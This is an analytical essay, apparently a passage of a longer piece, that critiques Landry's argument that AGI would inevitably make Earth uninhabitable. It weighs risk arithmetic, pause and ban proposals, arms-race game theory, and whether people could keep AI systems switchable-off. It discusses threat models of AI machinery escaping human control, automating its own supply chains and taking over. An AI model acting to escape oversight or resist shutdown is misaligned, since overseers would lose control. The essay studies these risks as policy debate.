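Landry's near-certainty depends on how the risk changes from year to year. Suppose an AGI has a constant 1% chance each year of an irreversible failure. The chance of failure within n years is then 1 − 0.99^n, or 63% over a century and 99.996% over 1,000 years. A modest but constant risk would therefore produce Landry's own estimate of at least 99.99% over the next millennia.

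If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every decade as people and machines learn from their mistakes, then the risk in year t, counting from zero, is 0.01 × 2^(−t/10). Over all time, the yearly risks add up to only about 0.15, and the total chance of failure is about 14%, which would be a terrible gamble but is far from certainty.

Failure is still certain eventually if the yearly risk falls too slowly. This would be the case if the risk were 1% divided by the number of years elapsed, yet the total risk over 1,000 years would be only about 7%. So even proving that failure is inevitable might not show that it is likely in the next millennium. To reach his estimate, Landry needs a reason why the yearly risk cannot keep falling. He claims that the unknowns surrounding a learning AGI never shrink, but he has not proved this.

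### Heat, clean rooms and poison

Landry's last premise is that machines need conditions that kill organic life. His examples come from chip-making, which requires almost dust-free rooms and temperatures of 500 to 1,500°C. Yen's summary adds that people need oxygen, which rusts machinery. In the first conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Landry went further and called all technology toxic. A body sickens when it has too much of something, such as lead, or too little of something it needs. Ecosystems recycle their materials, he said, whereas technology moves them in one direction, from the ground to a landfill. He tied this to the linear equations in neural networks, but "linear" has an unrelated meaning there, and factories can recycle metal.

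Chip factories are also weak evidence that AGI would make the planet lethal. Engineers keep the heat inside furnaces and the filtered air inside clean rooms, and people live safely nearby. Foundries and data centres cover only a tiny share of the Earth's land. Petillo calls the incompatibility uncontroversial in a summary of the argument. That is true inside a furnace, but to threaten everyone, the machinery would have to spread across the planet or poison the areas between its sites.

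Landry thinks an AGI would spread, and he compares people's position to that of wild animals today. Animals can't stop a bulldozer, and the people who build roads and cities rarely mean to harm the insects that die there. The comparison is a good reason to fear unlimited growth, but it doesn't show that an AGI's growth would have to be unlimited.

Porter objected that the machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answered that this was like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Some machines might leave, but others would stay, because Earth already had the factories and resources they needed. If nobody controls the population as a whole, Ellen is right, because resources in the asteroids give the machines that stay no reason to spare Earth. Porter's suggestion works only if something can keep the machines off Earth, so it depends on the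 earlier dispute about control.

Landry has also said that continued growth in energy use would make the Earth hotter than the surface of the Sun well within 400 years. The physics is sound, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and a planet can shed more heat only by getting hotter. But his date is too early for ordinary rates of growth. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and reaching the Sun's surface temperature, roughly 5,800 kelvin, would take about 1.6 billion times as much. That would take roughly 930 years at 2.3% annual growth, and doing it in 400 would require a little over 5%. At 2.3%, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years, which may be the figure he had in mind. His main argument does not depend on this remark, since machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable at a far lower temperature, or without heating it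 at all.

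## What he says about alignment research and a halt

Landry argues that if selection pushes machinery towards conditions that kill people, something has to push back for as long as the machinery exists. On The Jim Rutt Show he said that nothing in engineering, mathematics or algorithms could push hard enough. He sees social coordination as the only remaining option, meaning that people agree not to start the process. He compared the choice to the old film in which the only way to win a thermonuclear war is not to play.

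Someone could support a halt without being as certain as Landry, since even a one-in-ten chance that his argument is right would be a strong reason not to build AGI. But a halt would only work if people were able to keep refusing to build AGI for a very long time, and Landry says much less about that than about the limits of engineering.

### Are the benefits illusory?

Rutt asked Landry about the view of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, that AGI is the last invention humanity will need to make. Landry doubts only that AGI would keep working for people, and he allows that the benefits might look real for a while. He compares the enthusiasm to early hopes that the internet would strengthen democracy and relieve loneliness.

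In their second conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt raised "fully automated luxury communism", the idea that machines could provide for everyone if the public owned them. Landry replied that the power loom's promoters had also promised leisure, but the owners kept the profits and the displaced weavers got nothing. AI is also expensive to build and run, so whoever pays for it will want a return. He didn't think public ownership would solve the problem either, because he expects owners and public alike to lose their influence to the machinery over time. He told Rutt that even a dynasty of rulers would lose its influence, since a ruler who fears being overthrown by his heir won't teach the heir how the machines work.

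The loom is poor evidence that the benefits are illusory. Many weavers suffered badly, but cheap cloth was a real benefit to the people who wore it. Likewise, if an AGI cured someone's cancer in 2040, the cure would be real even if machinery made the Earth uninhabitable in 2500. Landry has a better case if he means that the benefits are too brief to justify the harm. That is a judgement about how much future generations matter, and he told Rutt that he thinks about what it would take for people to love living on Earth 1,500 years from now.

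### What should alignment researchers do?

Landry told Rutt he wants other analysts to learn his arguments so that they stop giving the public false confidence that AGI could turn out well.

In notes that a collaborator posted online, Landry argued that belief in even a small chance of alignment is so attractive that it overrides every other consideration. Investors imagine a 10,000-fold return, and researchers imagine being on the team that makes history, so they persuade themselves that they should keep developing AGI while doing more safety work. On this account, alignment research helps to justify building AGI whatever the researchers find.

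One reader replied that people who want faster AI progress may have different goals from Landry's, which is not a failure of reason. The reader gave alignment a 60% chance of being solved in 20 to 30 years, partly because most problems are solvable unless a theorem or a law of physics forbids it. When the collaborator asked for reasons, the reader admitted having no good ones. Landry's remarks about motives don't settle whether alignment is possible either, because researchers who want it to be possible can still be right that it is.

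He also has a technical reason for expecting little from further research. In a comment on *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, he ranked processes by abstraction, from molecular chemistry through economic exchange to values. He said that at each higher level, human and machine interests diverge more and control gets weaker. His conclusion, which he called "as comprehensive as it is discouraging", was that even minimal safety, meaning that the machine does not eventually kill everyone, is at too abstract a level to be controlled.

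He offers no way to measure any of this, and the part about control is often false. Engineers often find the higher level easier to control. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature, a fairly abstract property, without controlling individual air molecules.

It is unclear whether Landry wants alignment research to stop. He doesn't ask for that in either conversation with Rutt. In the forum comment announcing his February 2025 notes on superintelligence policy, he said only that the article he was answering had a lot of issues. In another forum comment, about academic and industry research, he wondered whether there should be a "something else" category, which sounds more like a wish to move the work than to end it. But he refused to discuss with Rutt which combinations of techniques might lead to AGI, because he didn't want to help anyone build it. He clearly thinks nobody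 should treat alignment research as a reason to go ahead with AGI. He leaves open whether it should continue for other purposes, such as making narrow systems more reliable.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes the more definite complaint that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, whether or not it escaped their control. A model that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to somebody who wants to make a weapon. Nielsen is therefore worried about alignment work that succeeds, unlike Landry, who objects to people putting faith in work he thinks must fail.

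### What he would keep and what he would change

Landry doesn't want people to give up technology, or even all AI. He would welcome translation tools and tools that give doctors a wider understanding of what can go wrong in the body. He is much more wary of an AI psychologist that helps a president become a dictator. He thinks narrow AI could cause severe social chaos within 20 or 30 years, though he fears AGI more.

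He would also use technology to repair ecosystems. He told Rutt that stopping all technology at once would leave nature disabled by the damage already done. His most ambitious example was raising mountains in the deserts of North Africa so that moist air would bring rain and turn the land green. This is hard to reconcile with his view that all technology is toxic. A project of that size would also need mines, heavy machinery and extensive planning, and governments would be tempted to give the planning to a general AI.

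Landry also wants business separated from government, as many countries separate church and state, and he wants communities to make decisions without market incentives dominating them. He says large institutions rely on transactions and hierarchy because nobody can keep track of a billion people or have relationships with them all, while communities rely on care. He thinks small-group methods could let people make wise decisions on a large scale while correcting for their evolved biases, and he would give indigenous people a say in decisions about ecosystems. He admits that nobody has done this before. In his view, the necessary psychology is very recent, and he compares expecting it of earlier generations to expecting a caveman to build the Golden Gate Bridge.

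Landry thinks existing governments generally could not stop people from using AI to prey on others. *Institutions Cannot Restrain Dark-Triad AI Exploitation*, a compilation of his notes, uses "dark triad" to refer to psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The notes list what Americans worry about most, including surveillance, fake content and cyberattacks, but Landry expects Americans to be more likely to notice criminals, predatory businesses and cult leaders using AI to extract money from them. He argues that regulators have too much to deal with, and that industry lobbyists understand the technology better and can use it themselves. He says new forms of government would have to be incorruptible.

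A ban on AGI might be easier to enforce than laws against AI-assisted fraud, because anyone with a laptop can attempt fraud, while training the most advanced models takes large data centres full of specialised chips. Governments that can't stop the fraud might therefore still be able to enforce a ban. Landry doesn't make this argument, though it would help his case.

### Rutt asks about a pause

In their second conversation, Rutt brought up an open letter, published a few days earlier, that called on laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He had signed it for the unusual reason that a pause would let open-source models catch up with the big companies' models. He didn't expect the pause to happen, and asked Landry how a well-designed civilisation would make such decisions.

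Landry talked about how to have relationships of care at scale. Later Rutt said more bluntly that people were like 12-year-olds who had found their grandfather's machine gun in the attic, and that one option was just to stop until they matured. Landry replied that one could hope for a smaller gap between what people can do and their awareness of what they should do, and then turned to values and what people really want. When Rutt pointed out that none of this would be close to finished by 2027 or 2028, Landry said that people may rise up once they have suffered enough, but he warned that a totalitarian state might by then have made it too late.

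Landry may be right that lasting restraint requires wiser people, but he didn't tell Rutt how a ban would work. He didn't say which systems it would forbid, who would inspect for them or what the penalties would be. Enforcement would also be awkward for him, because somebody would have to watch the data centres, and he distrusts the power that such watching brings.

Rutt suggested a concrete limit of about 4,000 watts of energy use per person, roughly what people in Portugal use. For 8 billion people that comes to 32 terawatts, far too little for waste heat to boil the oceans. Landry agreed that the real leverage was people's ability to make collective choices like that one. A cap would limit how much machinery people could run without anyone having to define AGI, but it would not prevent poisoning, and it would last only while people could enforce it.

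### Never, or not yet

Most proposals for a halt include a condition for restarting. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the 2023 pause letter. Its signatories wanted powerful systems developed only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Van Beek, in *Recommendations for AI Action Plan*, credits the letter with sparking a global debate, but the big laboratories kept training models.

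The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only after there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The proposed prohibition does not cover AGI that falls short of superintelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone. They want an international authority to monitor computing power, and suggest a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced graphics chips of 2024. *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the case from their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also recommends against building superintelligence and sets a minimum condition for reconsidering. Yudkowsky and Soares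 think much better methods and understanding could in principle change their conclusion.

Other plans differ in how much they would stop. Lawfare describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, as a policy plan for delaying superintelligence so that the disruption does not outweigh the benefits. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, is closer to Landry and proposes to close the gates to AGI as well as superintelligence and build other things instead. The mildest measure is Anthropic's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), the company's head, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

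The pause letter would allow AGI after a convincing safety breakthrough, and the 2025 statement would allow superintelligence if the public also agreed. Such a breakthrough would also remove Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection. Amodei intends to keep building with or without one. Landry would still oppose building AGI, because he thinks any apparent breakthrough must be mistaken.

The groups also want time for different things. A commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* wrote that most people who talk about buying time want it for technical progress on alignment. They doubted that even 100 years would be enough, and had come to put more weight on raising human intelligence. Landry thinks a century of technical work would bring us no closer to a safe AGI, but that people could use that time to learn to govern themselves better.

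A conditional ban looks better than a permanent one, provided the condition covers a long enough period. If Landry is right, the conditional ban should become permanent anyway, because no well-informed consensus that AGI is safe could ever form, and if he is wrong, it lets people find out. The period matters because scientists might agree that a system would behave well for 50 years, and it could still fail Landry's test by making the planet uninhabitable after 500. Landry could answer that any condition preserves the hope that investors exploit. That is a real political risk, but a flat "never" will also be hard to defend for centuries if the theory behind it remains unproven.

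### Rivals who would rather not stop

Rutt thought that even if companies backed away from AI, the threat of war alone would force states to race. This is a multipolar trap. For example, suppose two governments are each deciding whether to build AGI. If both refrain, each scores 3. If only one builds, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. If both build, each scores 1. Each government does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 1 instead of 3.

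Suppose both governments accept Landry's argument and give a score of 0 to any outcome in which anyone builds. Neither can then gain by building, and both still score 3 if they refrain. This is a good reason for Landry to put so much effort into spreading his argument, but his timetable weakens the effect. If the harm takes centuries, a government that cares only about the next 20 years could accept his whole argument and still prefer the 4 from building to the 3 from refraining.

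Landry's argument that any barrier around an AGI will leak because everything fails eventually also applies to a treaty banning AGI. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. He can reasonably reply that a lapse need not be fatal, because the process he fears takes generations and people could restore the ban before the machinery became self-sufficient. But that reply doesn't cover a fast takeover of the kind Yudkowsky fears, which might leave no time to restore the ban.

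### The cost of going without

If AGI is never built, people may die whom it could have saved. Suppose an AGI would prevent 6 million early deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths worldwide, for 200 years, or 1.2 billion in total. If it were then certain to kill everyone, the loss would be some 8 billion people and all their descendants, and refusing to build it would clearly be right. If the chance were only 10%, the expected loss among people alive at the time would be 800 million, which is less than the number saved. The decision would then depend on how much weight to give to everyone who would have been born later.

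Landry gives them great weight, and many people would agree with him. Refusing to build AGI also means giving up less if narrow systems can supply some of the same medicines and materials. But he can't avoid the comparison by calling the benefits illusory, because even on his own account they might last for generations.

### If AGI is already here

In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that the AGI era had begun. If he is right, it is too late for a policy of never building AGI, though Landry had already applied the term to GPT-4 in one sense in 2023. His prediction of harm could still hold, because he wrote in his notes that lethal changes to the environment will follow if AGI "comes to exist and continues to exist". People who accept his argument should therefore want to switch the systems off.

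People can still shut AI systems down, because people run the power stations and make the chips. Landry doubts that they will, and predicts that once AGI exists, the tendency to keep it running will become overwhelming. This is plausible, since a company that depends on an AI for its daily work would lose money from the first day of a shutdown, while the harm he describes might be centuries away.

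Rutt suggested a compromise that doesn't require a shutdown. People could keep using early AGIs but keep humans in the design process and forbid the machines to automate their own supply chains, so that somebody could always turn them off. Landry said this would work for a time, but he expects automation to creep in anyway, for example when a company automates some of the tools it used for one model before it builds the next. Each lapse makes the machinery a little less dependent on people, and competition makes the change hard to reverse, because a firm that brought its workers back would have higher costs than its rivals.

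A rule that applied to every firm would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country. Inspectors could check whether a chip factory or a power station still needed its staff, which is much easier than checking whether an AI is aligned. The arms race between countries that makes a ban on AGI difficult would make this rule difficult too.
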